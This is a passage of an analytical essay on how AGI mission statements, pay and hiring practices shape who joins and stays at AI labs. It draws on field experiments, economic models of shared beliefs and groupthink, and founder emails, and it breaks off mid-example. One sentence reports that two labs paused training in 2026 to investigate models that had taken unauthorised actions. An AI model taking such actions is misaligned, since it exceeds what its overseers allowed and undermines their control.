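Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that higher pay attracted applicants of higher ability who were no less motivated. They suggest that ability and public service motivation may be correlated in the population. If so, a salary high enough to attract able people will also attract motivated ones.

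Erika Deserranno found the opposite in Uganda, where BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting women to provide basic health services in their own villages. BRAC paid them no salary, but they could sell household goods such as soap and salt at a profit. Their earnings varied widely, so Deserranno could truthfully advertise different amounts for the same job. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, some women read that they could earn up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), others read that they would earn at least 7,000 (about $2), and a third group saw a figure of 30,000.

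The high pay figure attracted an average of three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the low one. But *Essays in Development Economics* (Deserranno 2015), an early version of the research, reports that women who had volunteered in the health sector were 36 percent less likely to apply when they saw the high figure, while women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to. The women BRAC hired also differed. When Deserranno invited them to donate privately to a public health charity, those from the high-pay group gave 55 percent less than those from the low-pay group.

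After two years, the high-pay recruits were also about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. Disappointment may explain some of this, because most of them must have earned much less than advertised. But when Deserranno controlled for how prosocial the recruits were, the gap shrank by 40 percent and was no longer statistically significant. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno 2019), the published version, confirms that the most socially motivated recruits stayed longer and performed better.

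| | Mexico | Zambia | Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Salary | Emphasis on career or community | Advertised earnings |
| Ability of applicants | Higher with the higher salary | Higher with the career posters | Similar education in all groups |
| Motivation of applicants | Higher on a questionnaire, but less past charity work, with the higher salary | Slightly lower with the career posters, perhaps by chance | Past volunteers less likely to apply when earnings looked high |
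| Effect on hiring | More people took the job | More able and effective recruits | Less prosocial recruits, who quit sooner |

Deserranno attributes her result to what women inferred about the job from the advertised earnings. BRAC was new to these villages, and nobody there had done this work. In a separate experiment with more than 6,800 women, about 47 percent of those who saw the high figure thought that health promoters did the job mainly to earn money, compared with 40 percent of those who saw the low one. Women who saw the high figure also expected the job to involve more selling and less health care. So women who wanted to help may have stayed away because they thought the job was sales work. Deserranno argues that higher pay should not have this effect when people already know the job and the employer. The Mexican programme was also new, but applicants knew the government, and a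 higher salary gave them no reason to think they would have to sell anything.

The range of ability among candidates probably mattered too. In Mexico, higher pay could bring in people with better alternatives, and some of them were highly motivated. Deserranno suggests that the Ugandan women differed too little in education and income for higher pay to have this effect.

The effect on hiring also depends on the number of applicants per post. BRAC had only two or three, so it could not easily make up for the loss of a committed volunteer. Zambia's panels had nearly five people to interview for each post and could pick able applicants who also cared about the work.

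Deserranno's results and those from Mexico disagree less than the headline results suggest. Dal Bó and colleagues relied mainly on what applicants wrote about their own attitudes. Their results on past behaviour were mixed. Applicants at the higher salary were just as likely as those at the lower salary to have volunteered in the previous year, but about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work. The difference in charity work is some sign of the pattern Deserranno found, although a much weaker one.

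In *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues tested ways of recruiting agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone and found that none improved the service. Financial incentives and community monitoring did improve it, with little loss of motivation. Together, these experiments give little reason to expect that high pay will generally drive out people who care about a mission, though it can when they take the pay as a sign that the job is about something else.

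### Accepting less pay

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) offered short online jobs, told a random selection of workers about the employer's social responsibility, and observed how much pay they wanted. One employer was a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The other was a real startup on Elance, a freelancing website, as she explained in *Can Companies Pay Less by Doing Good*, an article for the research network ARCS.

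On Mechanical Turk, the message lowered the average pay workers asked for only slightly. However, the best workers, who would otherwise have asked for more than the rest, no longer did. On Elance, people who learned about the startup's social responsibility bid 44 percent less for the same job.

These discounts look like those in Besley and Ghatak's model, where a worker accepts lower pay because she values the employer's success. But Burbano told Columbia Business School that even purely self-interested people preferred responsible employers, because they expected a company that treated the community well to treat its staff well. An AI researcher might likewise accept lower pay from a lab with a reputation for safety because she expects its managers to be honest with her. So even if outsiders could measure the pay discount at a lab, they could not tell from it how many of the staff believed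 in the mission.

The Elance discount is also a poor guide to how much pay people would give up in a permanent job. A freelancer who bids low for a small task loses little and can bid higher for the next one.

### Working harder for a cause

Workers' own values seem to matter more for effort than for pay demands. Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that a message about an employer's charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, and that the most prosocial workers responded most. But *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers in which 24 percent more shirked when their employer introduced corporate social responsibility.

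All of these employers had missions that few people would object to. In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) used the 2012 US presidential election to study what happens when people work for a cause they oppose. They surveyed students about their politics and about two weeks later began inviting them to a laboratory, without making the connection obvious. The 207 participants had 15 minutes to address and stuff campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio. Carpenter and Gong randomly assigned each student to work for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney and paid them $20, plus 50 cents or $1 per letter in some sessions.

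Students working for the candidate of the party they favoured completed an average of 15.6 letters, 72 percent more than the 9.1 completed by those working for the other side. Opposition accounted for more of this gap than enthusiasm did. Compared with students who did not feel strongly about either candidate, those working for the side they favoured completed about a quarter more letters, and those working for the other side completed 43 percent fewer.

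Many mismatched students refused to do the work. Up to 45 percent completed no letters, compared with only one matched student. Among students who did some work, matching raised output by only 19 percent. The strength of matched students' preferences made little difference to their output, but mismatched students who had been willing to give more money to their preferred candidate completed fewer letters for his opponent.

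Paying students by the letter overcame much of this resistance. It raised the output of mismatched students by 86 percent, from 6.3 letters to 11.8, and nearly halved the share who did nothing. It raised the output of matched students by only 13 percent. This agrees with the motivated-agent model, in which money can substitute for a shared mission. *Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2016), the published version, reports the same pattern in its abstract.

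Another set of experiments, *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, seems to contradict these results. Employers could pay less when the work served a prosocial mission, but matching workers to a mission instead of assigning one at random did not change their effort, even in a group selected for its motivation. The two findings are compatible if avoiding a mission one opposes matters most. Someone who prefers one good cause to another may still work hard for her second choice, but a committed Democrat working for Romney was doing something she thought harmful.

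In *What drives motivated agents*, workers responded mostly to whether the employer shared their mission, and less to whether their work happened to benefit that mission. If AI lab staff are similar, a researcher who stopped believing that her leaders cared about safety might work less hard even if her own project remained useful. Laboratory experiments involve small sums of money, though, and a researcher with valuable shares in her employer has other reasons to keep working.

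### Who stays

Selection continues after people are hired, because those who find the work less meaningful may leave. Ashraf and Bandiera, who had worked on the Zambian experiment, and two other economists later studied this at a large multinational company. For *Meaning at Work* (2025), they randomised the order in which 2,976 white-collar employees took part in a programme called "Discover Your Purpose", and followed them for two years. A 2024 draft describes the programme as a day-long workshop in which people reflected on important experiences. It took place in 14 countries.

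Performance rose because the weakest performers either improved or left. According to the abstract of *Meaning At Work*, well-paid employees who found little meaning in their jobs also left. Before the programme, some people had evidently been staying in such jobs for the money. The notes to *Finding meaning at work* (2025), a podcast with Bandiera, also mention that the programme increased the rate at which people quit.

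The workshop asked people about their own purposes and did not try to persuade them to adopt the company's, so a mission speech from a chief executive could have quite different effects. Chicago Booth's *Purpose at Work Translates into Performance* reports that the company had also promised not to exploit what employees revealed and not to cut their pay if they performed better. In the same article, Virginia Minni, one of the economists, warned that such programmes can backfire if employees feel manipulated.

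Still, the result shows how a company can become more like-minded without changing anyone's values or how it hires. If a lab keeps asking its staff to think about the mission, people who see the job mainly as a source of income may be more likely to leave.

The Ugandan experiment had similar results. Recruits who had volunteered in the health sector were 13 percentage points less likely to quit than those who had not, and the most prosocial recruits were less put off by earning less than they had expected. This supports the third premise of the claim, that mission-minded staff accept more, but only for worse terms for themselves. The recruits did not have to choose between the mission and other people's safety.

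### What carries over to AI labs

These experiments make it plausible that mission framing changes who applies to AI labs, but the effect there could be very different in size. Most of the people in the field experiments on public-service jobs had few good alternatives. Only 14 percent of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied. In the Zambian communities, just over half of the people with enough schooling to apply were out of work or doing unpaid work, and the new job paid $290 a month. AI researchers often choose between several well-paid jobs, so an extra reason to prefer one employer may matter more to them.

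High pay also makes joining a lab weaker evidence of commitment. Ashraf and colleagues expected the most able Zambian applicants to be prosocial because they could have earned more elsewhere, but researchers who join frontier labs often give up little or no income.

Deserranno's result is less likely to apply to the leading labs, because candidates already know a lot about them. It could apply to a new company or an unfamiliar safety job. BRAC's recruits had to guess how much of their time would go on health visits and how much on selling soap. A safety researcher may similarly wonder whether she will be looking for dangers or helping to release a product, and a very large pay offer might make her suspect the latter.

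The makeup of a lab's staff also depends on how the lab chooses among applicants. Zambia's panels chose mainly on skill, which is partly why the posters' effect on applicants' motivation did not carry over to the people hired. A lab whose interviewers gave more weight to candidates' motives could end up with like-minded staff even if its recruiting pages had little effect on who applied.

None of these experiments measured anything like lab commitment. The prosocial applicants in Zambia and Uganda wanted to help their neighbours, which is closer to goal commitment. They had no reason to think that villagers would suffer if a rival charity did the work. An employer could attract many such people without attracting anyone who thought the employer had to beat its competitors.

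Whether a private company should build AGI is also much more controversial than whether children should be healthy, so the election experiment is the closest comparison in that respect, even though it lasted 15 minutes and used students. It suggests that a disputed mission may affect a workforce mainly by keeping opponents out. Carpenter and Gong assigned students to campaigns, but a student unwilling to stuff letters for Romney would be unlikely to apply to work for him. If people who think AGI should not be built avoid the labs for the same reason, few employees will object to the mission itself. Objections to particular methods or releases need not become rarer, because someone can want AGI built and still think her company is doing it dangerously. And since extra pay persuaded many students to work for a candidate they opposed, high pay at labs may attract some sceptics who would otherwise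 stay away because of the mission.

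## How AGI missions select for beliefs

A nurse who takes a job for the sake of a hospital's mission has to care about patients, but she does not have to accept any disputed fact. Nobody doubts that people fall ill or that treatment can help them. An AGI mission depends on beliefs as well as values, and three of those beliefs are contentious:

1. AGI could arrive soon.
2. Somebody will build it, whatever any single company does.
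3. It is better for this company to build it, or to be among the first, than to leave it to others.

Sam Altman expressed versions of the second and third in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, about six months before they and several others launched OpenAI. He wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" stop developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages that became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

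Someone can care just as much about humanity and reject any of the three beliefs. If she thinks AGI is fifty years away, she may prefer to work on malaria. If she thinks the leading companies are building it only because they are racing each other, she would see joining one as adding to the danger. And if she thinks the companies are roughly equally careful, the mission gives her no reason to choose one over another, or over a government regulator.

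Even mild selection on these beliefs could make a lab's staff unusual. Suppose 800 researchers care equally about how AI turns out, half of them accept each belief, and the three beliefs are independent. Only 100 researchers accept all three. If a lab hires 40 of those 100, and 70 of the other 700 for the pay or the research, believers will make up 36 percent of its staff but only 12.5 percent of the field. (In reality the beliefs probably go together, so believers would be more common in both.)

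Lab staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to take their AGI forecasts seriously. But if people who expect AGI to arrive late seldom join labs, widespread agreement inside a lab that it is coming soon is weaker evidence than the same agreement among researchers who weren't selected for that belief.

### Why people want colleagues who agree with them

In *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (2010), the economist Eric Van den Steen models how such agreement arises, often without anyone intending it. People in his model differ in what they think is true, rather than in what they want, as in Besley and Ghatak's model. They have differing priors, meaning that they start out with different beliefs even when they have the same information. So when a manager disagrees with a candidate, he thinks she is wrong, rather than that she knows something that might change his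 mind.

In a simplified example, a company chooses between a fast strategy and a slow one. Only one is right, and choosing it is worth 100. The manager is 80 percent sure the fast strategy is right, but he cannot supervise everything, so he has to leave the choice to an employee.

The manager expects a gain of 80 if he hires someone who agrees with him, because she will choose the fast strategy. He expects only 20 if he hires someone who favours the slow strategy. He will therefore screen out a candidate who disagrees with him, even if her greater skill would add 30 under either strategy, because he would still expect only 50 from her.

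**Self-sorting.** The candidate makes the same calculation. If she is 80 percent sure that the slow strategy is right, she gives a company full of people who favour the fast one only a 20 percent chance of choosing correctly. If she would own shares or cares about the outcome, she will look instead for a company whose managers agree with her, so the first company never has to reject her.

**Shared experience.** Suppose someone who gives the fast strategy only a 20 percent chance of being right joins anyway. Projects using the strategy succeed 90 percent of the time if it is right and 30 percent of the time if it is wrong. After three successes in a row, her confidence in it should rise from 20 to 87 percent and the manager's from 80 to 99 percent, which narrows their disagreement from 60 percentage points to 12. Van den Steen calls this "manager-directed joint learning" because the manager's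 choices determine what everyone learns about.

In an AI lab, shared experience would affect the three beliefs differently. Staff see new evidence about the speed of progress every time they train a model. They see hardly any evidence about whether the world is better off with their company in the race, because nobody can observe a world in which the company stayed out. If new recruits came to share their colleagues' view on that question, the colleagues would probably have influenced them more than the evidence did.

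The manager's preference for agreement depends on how sure he is. At 55 percent confidence, he would expect 55 from the employee who agreed with him and 75 from the more skilled one who disagreed, so he would hire her. His preference also depends on how much the employee's decisions matter. If the right choice were worth only 10, agreement would be worth 6 to him, and her extra skill would easily outweigh it. Van den Steen finds that shared beliefs are stronger where the manager has strong beliefs, and among more important employees. Founders convinced that AGI is coming and that they should build it fit the first condition well, and senior researchers at a lab fit the second.

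Prendergast's argument for hiring people who disagree with the employer applies to investigators whom their superiors can overrule, such as a lab's safety testers. It doesn't conflict with Van den Steen's model, in which employees make the decisions themselves, as a head of training does.

An earlier version of the model, in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (Van den Steen, 2005), also predicts that managers will be most selective about early hires, because a company's early mix of beliefs influences its later mix. The culture can then outlast its founders.

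The model also explains why outsiders may think a company's staff are too alike. Suppose an outsider considers the two strategies equally likely to be right. She would give the manager's preferred candidate and the one he turned away the same 50 percent chance of choosing correctly, so in her view he gave up 30 in skill for nothing. Managers can delegate more safely to like-minded staff, but Van den Steen still finds that from an outsider's perspective "firms invest on average too much in homogeneity". This holds even if the outsider is wrong about the strategy. An ordinary company's mistakes would mainly harm its owners, whereas an AI lab's could also harm people who had no say in whom it hired.

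### What the mission statements contain

Labs differ in how many of the three beliefs they put into their missions. OpenAI's one-sentence mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, assumes that AGI will exist but does not imply that OpenAI should build it. That idea comes from the Charter, which requires OpenAI to be at the cutting edge.

The mission statement in OpenAI's US tax filings has changed more. In the 2022 filing, as The Fletcher School noted, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 has only the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Fortune (2026) linked the removal of "safely" to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. Willison, who compared the filings year by year, found that OpenAI added the word only in 2022, although Fortune wrote that it had been in every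 previous filing.

The change probably had little effect on who applied. Candidates are unlikely to read OpenAI's tax forms, but OpenAI recommends the Charter to them, and the Charter has contained the shorter sentence since 2018. The change could still matter to existing staff as a sign of where the company was going.

Anthropic's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, does not include a date or a claim about rivals. Google DeepMind's mission of building AI responsibly to benefit humanity is similar, and a person could accept it while thinking AGI was far off. By contrast, Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced itself with the claim that superintelligence was within reach. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman,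 2026) reports that Sutskever has also said the company might not release a product until it finds a fundamentally better way to make powerful AI safe. If mission statements select for beliefs, we should find that new recruits to Safe Superintelligence expect superintelligence sooner than DeepMind's do.

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Half of them thought it would probably arrive within 15 years, but their estimates varied widely, so a strongly worded mission had not by then produced a workforce that agreed on timing. To tell whether OpenAI's staff were unusual, we would need to know how similar researchers elsewhere answered the same question that year.

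### Using the mission to recruit

OpenAI's founders wrote their first public statement largely to attract researchers. Co-founder Greg Brockman sent Musk a draft in November 2015 and said it mainly needed to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Two weeks later Musk wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." He conceded in his own draft that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", and hoped the best people would care more about the goal and the structure.

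The founders may still have believed in the mission. Altman had given Musk much the same reasons in private months earlier, although he was then trying to interest Musk in the project. A sincere founder would also want to tell recruits what the company was for.

The emails raise more doubt about openness, which was part of OpenAI's early appeal. In January 2016 Sutskever told the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded that openness had been mostly a recruiting tactic. That is a reasonable reading of Sutskever's email, but when a magazine's fact checker asked about openness two months later, Brockman proposed to answer with a different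 reason, that giving research away was best for the world in the short term, and to say that this might change.

Either way, people who joined OpenAI because it published its research were drawn by a practice its leaders already expected to drop. Brockman hinted at this in his answer, but a recruit could easily have missed the hint.

The founders also discussed how far the mission could replace money. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had signed up. He thought they were all "motivated by the mission" but suggested raising their pay anyway, by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He told Musk that the team was in high spirits and was saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. According to Brockman, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day and asked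 for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. OpenAI used the mission, the money and the promise together, so it is impossible to tell which kept the team from leaving.

By February 2016 Brockman was considering low pay as a test of commitment. Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting an offer but worried about the pay cut. OpenAI's standard offer was a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Brockman asked whether they should tell Tulloch to join only if he was "excited enough to take that kind of paycut". In Van den Steen's terms, that would be an inexpensive way to screen for belief, because a sceptic would turn down the offer. Musk rejected the idea, writing "Let's go higher" and warning that DeepMind would otherwise beat them. Competition for scarce researchers had weakened the test within three months of OpenAI's launch, and at present-day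 salaries it hardly exists.

An employer that pays well has to judge commitment in other ways, which is difficult even among close colleagues. In September 2017, after almost two years of working with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever emailed him to ask, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. An interviewer has much less evidence of a candidate's motives than they had of Altman's.

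OpenAI later tied employees' pay partly to how well they adhered to the Charter, according to a passage of Hao's article that The Next Web (2020) quoted. The passage does not specify who judged this or how much money was involved. The effect on dissent would depend on what counted as adherence. The Charter includes both promises about safety and the aim of staying at the forefront, so managers could have rewarded an employee who held the company to those promises, or penalised one who argued for slowing down.

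Anthropic's interviews test whether candidates share its mission. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), Nick Lewis, Anthropic's head of sales and marketing recruitment, said every candidate has a culture interview, whatever the job. He said the company was comfortable rejecting "even top-tier talent" who did not share its mission and values, and wanted people who hoped to help the world get through "AI's transformation" safely. The interview seems to test beliefs as well as values, because a candidate who doubts that AI will transform the world would struggle to pass it sincerely.

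Anthropic's interviewers need only 30 days at the company, along with training in its culture and values. A fast-growing lab may have little choice, but people who have just passed the culture screen can then help decide who passes next. This is one way a culture can persist while most of the staff are new. Lewis also described regular question sessions with leaders, anonymous feedback and room for disagreement. If these work as he described them, a company can screen for its mission and still hear objections. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, wrote the piece with Lewis as advice for startups, so it is better evidence of how Anthropic wants to recruit than of how often its interviewers reject sceptics.

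### Who stays

SignalFire's retention figures are the most widely quoted evidence that Anthropic's mission keeps people. They cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Two years after joining, 80 percent of Anthropic's hires were still there, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

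These figures don't follow the strength of the missions. DeepMind, whose mission contains the fewest contentious beliefs, did almost as well as Anthropic, while OpenAI, with its Charter, did only slightly better than Meta. Anthropic was also a small and increasingly valuable company in those years, which would have given anyone a reason to stay. As Van den Steen warns, a strong culture may be a result of a company's success as much as a cause of it.

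SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Fortune, 2025). Part of such a gap can come from the labs' sizes. If a lab with 5,000 people and a lab with 500 each lost 1 percent of their staff to the other, 50 people would move to the smaller lab and 5 to the larger one, a ratio of 10 to 1 even though the two labs were equally attractive.

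More recently, the company Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported Zeki's estimates of how many people each lab hired for every one who left.

| Company | Hires per departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |
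| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |

Growth inflates these ratios. If two labs each lost 10 percent of their staff in a year, a lab that grew by 152 percent would make about 16 hires per departure, while a lab that grew by 27 percent would make fewer than 4. But growth does not explain the whole difference. The two columns together imply that in a year Anthropic lost roughly 7 percent of the staff it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost roughly 21 percent. The estimate is crude because the columns cover different periods, but Anthropic seems to lose unusually few people.

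DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in 2023, and some of the reasons for its fall sound like the loss of a mission. DeepMind has tightened its rules on publishing research and reorganised much of its work around Google's Gemini models. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former engineer told Nolan, adding that they then had to build products for Google. This engineer missed the mission of open-ended science, which is unrelated to whether AGI is near or DeepMind has to build it first. Other current and former staff mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

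Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. A safety mission doesn't easily explain the moves to Meta. It could explain the moves to Anthropic, but so could the prospect of valuable equity.

### Meta's offers and the losses at Thinking Machines

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to hire leading researchers from its rivals for a new superintelligence group. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers. According to OODA Loop, he said that doing so would be unfair to equally talented people whom Meta had not approached, and that employees were staying anyway. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that OpenAI, by contrast, signalled pay rises for some employees after Meta's recruiting drive.

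Gizmodo's *The Hidden Cost of OpenAI's Genius* reports that OpenAI's stock awards to employees grew more than fivefold in a year, to $4.4 billion.

If Anthropic staff turned down much better offers from Meta, that would be strong evidence that the mission kept them there. But Amodei had an incentive to sound confident, and he did not publish how many people received offers, how large the offers were or how many accepted. Staff who expected their Anthropic shares to rise sharply could also have refused Meta for financial reasons. SignalFire's retention figures don't resolve the question, because they cover a two-year period that ended before Meta's recruiting campaign.

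Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had trouble keeping even its founding team. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of about $12 billion. Tulloch, by then a cofounder, left for Meta later that year. In January 2026 two more cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, also from the founding team. Reports followed that at least two more researchers were leaving.

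Kahn and Goldman suggested several reasons for the departures. New labs cannot pay as much cash as established ones, their shares are riskier, and they may struggle to get enough computer chips. Thinking Machines had released only one product, and its unclear direction had frustrated some staff. A former OpenAI researcher who knew people there said that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise", and that the company had recently resolved the problems with its direction.

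Thinking Machines might have been more vulnerable because its mission was weak, but Safe Superintelligence, whose mission is much more demanding, also lost a cofounder, Daniel Gross, to Meta. These are a few prominent people who received exceptional offers, and most employees never face such a choice. But the prominent people make the decisions that matter most, so Van den Steen would expect a company to choose them most carefully for their beliefs.

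### Separating the mission from other explanations

Joining a lab is weak evidence that someone holds all three beliefs. A safety researcher with only goal commitment may join because she expects her own work there to do some good, even if she thinks governments should stop every company from building superintelligence.

Computing power and talented colleagues also attract people. Computing power is not enough by itself, since DeepMind has Google's and still lost researchers. Colleagues seem to matter a good deal. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. They may have agreed with him about AI or liked working with him.

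Earlier membership of the AI safety community is harder to separate from the mission. The community is a loose network of researchers, charities and online forums that were concerned with catastrophic risks from AI before the labs became large companies. If a lab hires through that network, its staff will share beliefs they held long before they read its recruiting page. The lab would still be selecting for beliefs, but rewriting its mission statement would do little to change whom it hired.

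Equity also overlaps with the mission as a reason to stay. An employee who plans to give most of her shares to charity may stay until they vest for the same reason she joined.

Different data would help with each explanation:

| Explanation | Useful data |
|---|---|
| Pay | All the offers each person received, including those she refused |
| Equity | Departures just before and just after shares vest or staff can sell them |
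| Computing resources | Departures after a change in the computing power available to each researcher |
| Colleagues | Whether people follow former teammates to labs with different missions |
| Safety community | Applicants' beliefs and contacts before they applied, and who referred them |

The labs already hold most of the records on offers, vesting and referrals. They would also need to ask applicants when they expect AGI, whether someone will build it regardless and which company they would trust with it. The best time to ask is before interviews, with a promise that interviewers will not see the answers, so that candidates have no reason to exaggerate. Asking again after a year or two would help separate selection from socialisation.

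A lab could also copy the Zambian experiment and randomly vary whether its job adverts emphasise the mission, the research or the pay. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, many employees will be able to sell their shares for the first time. A wave of departures soon afterwards would suggest that some people had been staying for the money. Those who stayed after becoming rich would have another reason, but it could as easily be their colleagues or the work as the mission.

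## What committed staff come to accept

An employee who holds all three beliefs behind an AGI mission already has most of an argument for building something she fears. Coxon, as quoted by CTech, gives a version of this argument to explain why Anthropic's staff keep going "despite the risk". Staff who accept the argument can see a danger as a reason to carry on. This matters for the third step of the claim about labs, that people who join for the mission accept more for its sake.

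### The argument for building it anyway

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever this company does.
2. A less careful company would do it worse.
3. A company can influence how AGI turns out only if it is at the front.
4. So the company is justified in doing whatever keeps it at the front, even if that is dangerous.

The argument that a careful company should compete to build AGI despite the danger is a serious one. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful company builds AGI first and 20 percent if a careless one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20 percent. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15 percent. Someone who refuses to take part because AGI might kill people would be giving up a five-percentage-point reduction in that risk.

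The first premise is most convincing when applied to a single employee. If she resigns, her company will probably replace her, and AGI will arrive at about the same time. It is less convincing when applied to a leading company, whose progress gives its rivals a reason to hurry. It also leaves open when somebody will build AGI, and a five-year delay could matter a great deal if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems. The belief can also help make itself true, because if companies keep building partly for fear of their competitors, as Marks said, each gives the others a reason to continue. The staff who signed the July 2026 letter evidently thought the pace could change.

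The second premise may well be true of some company, and employees see a lot of evidence about their own company that outsiders don't. But staff at any lab can say the same. Altman, who helped start OpenAI, wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI. If the staff of three labs each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least two groups are wrong. An employee will find it hard to tell whether her group is one of them, because she knows her colleagues' good intentions and hears about rivals mainly when something goes wrong.

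Competition can also cancel the benefit of being more careful. Suppose the careful company's entry intensifies the race, so that everyone tests less and both risks rise by five points, to 15 and 25 percent. If each company is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 20 percent, the same as if the careful company had stayed out. If both risks rise by more than five points, its entry makes the world more dangerous, even though it is still more careful than its rival.

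There are good reasons to believe the third premise. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, and governments are more likely to listen to the companies that build them. According to Nolan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that making future AI safer will require more powerful AI. If he is right, a company that fell behind could not do some of the most useful safety work. But then almost any advance in capability also counts as progress on safety, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify waiting. Leading is also of limited use to a company that will never risk its lead, because it cannot slow down in the hope that others will follow. Pachocki himself, however, called the race towards self-improving AI risky, and favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules for all the companies.

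### Where the argument stops

Someone who accepts all three premises still needs to know when they stop justifying the next step. Suppose the company's place at the front is worth the five points in the first calculation, and that every year it must either take a shortcut that adds one point of risk or fall behind. One is less than five, so it takes the shortcut, and it makes the same choice each year for the same reason. After six years it has added six points of risk to protect a benefit of five. Each decision seemed reasonable on its own, but someone who had foreseen all six would not have started.

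Some people join a lab already thinking about when it should stop. Joe Carlsmith moved from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. When he explained his reasons publicly, he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally. He had goal commitment but little lab commitment, so he could join without believing that whatever keeps Anthropic in front is justified.

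Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also took steps to pause training in 2026 while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions, although both were reportedly working on more powerful models as well. A company can pause briefly without losing its lead, so these pauses are weak evidence of what either company would do if it had to choose between stopping and staying ahead.

### How denial spreads through a group

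People can accept a bad argument after thinking about it honestly, but they can also do so because the alternative is too unpleasant to believe. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models how beliefs of this second kind spread through an organisation.

In his model, the members of a group share a project that may be good or bad. Each person chooses whether to work on it (*e* = 1) or not (*e* = 0). What she eventually gets from the project is

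*U* = θ[α*e* + (1 − α)*ē*]

Here θ is the value of the project, and *ē* is the average effort of everyone else. (In Besley and Ghatak's model, θ was the worker's own motivation.) The size of α determines how much her result depends on her own effort rather than her colleagues'. If θ is negative, working on the project does harm.

She also has feelings about the result before it arrives. While she waits, she enjoys hope or suffers dread, in proportion to what she expects. Leaving out discounting, her total payoff is

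−*ce* + *s*E[*U*] + *U*

where *c* is the cost of working, E[*U*] is the result she expects, and *s* is how strongly hope and dread affect her.

Everyone then receives the same news about the project. If the news is bad, each person can accept it and stop working, or explain it away and carry on. Explaining it away lets them stay hopeful, but it also means they keep working on something harmful.

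Suppose a good project is worth 10, a bad one is worth −10, and nine projects in ten are good. The effort of working counts as −1, *s* is 0.25, and α is 0.2, so four-fifths of her result depends on her colleagues. Suppose also that the news is bad.

If her colleagues accept the news, they stop working. If she accepts it and stops too, her payoff is 0. If she denies it, she works, which lowers her payoff by 1 for the effort and by 2 for the harm she does herself, while hope raises it by 2.5. Her payoff is then −0.5, so she does better to accept the news.

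If her colleagues deny the news, their work will lose her 8 whatever she does. If she faces the news, she also dreads that loss, which takes away another 2, for a total of −10. If she joins them in denying it, she loses 1 through the effort of working and eventually the full 10, but until then she has hope worth 2, for a total of −9. The hope is worth a little less than before because she knows she tends to explain bad news away, so she is only 90 percent sure that the project is good.

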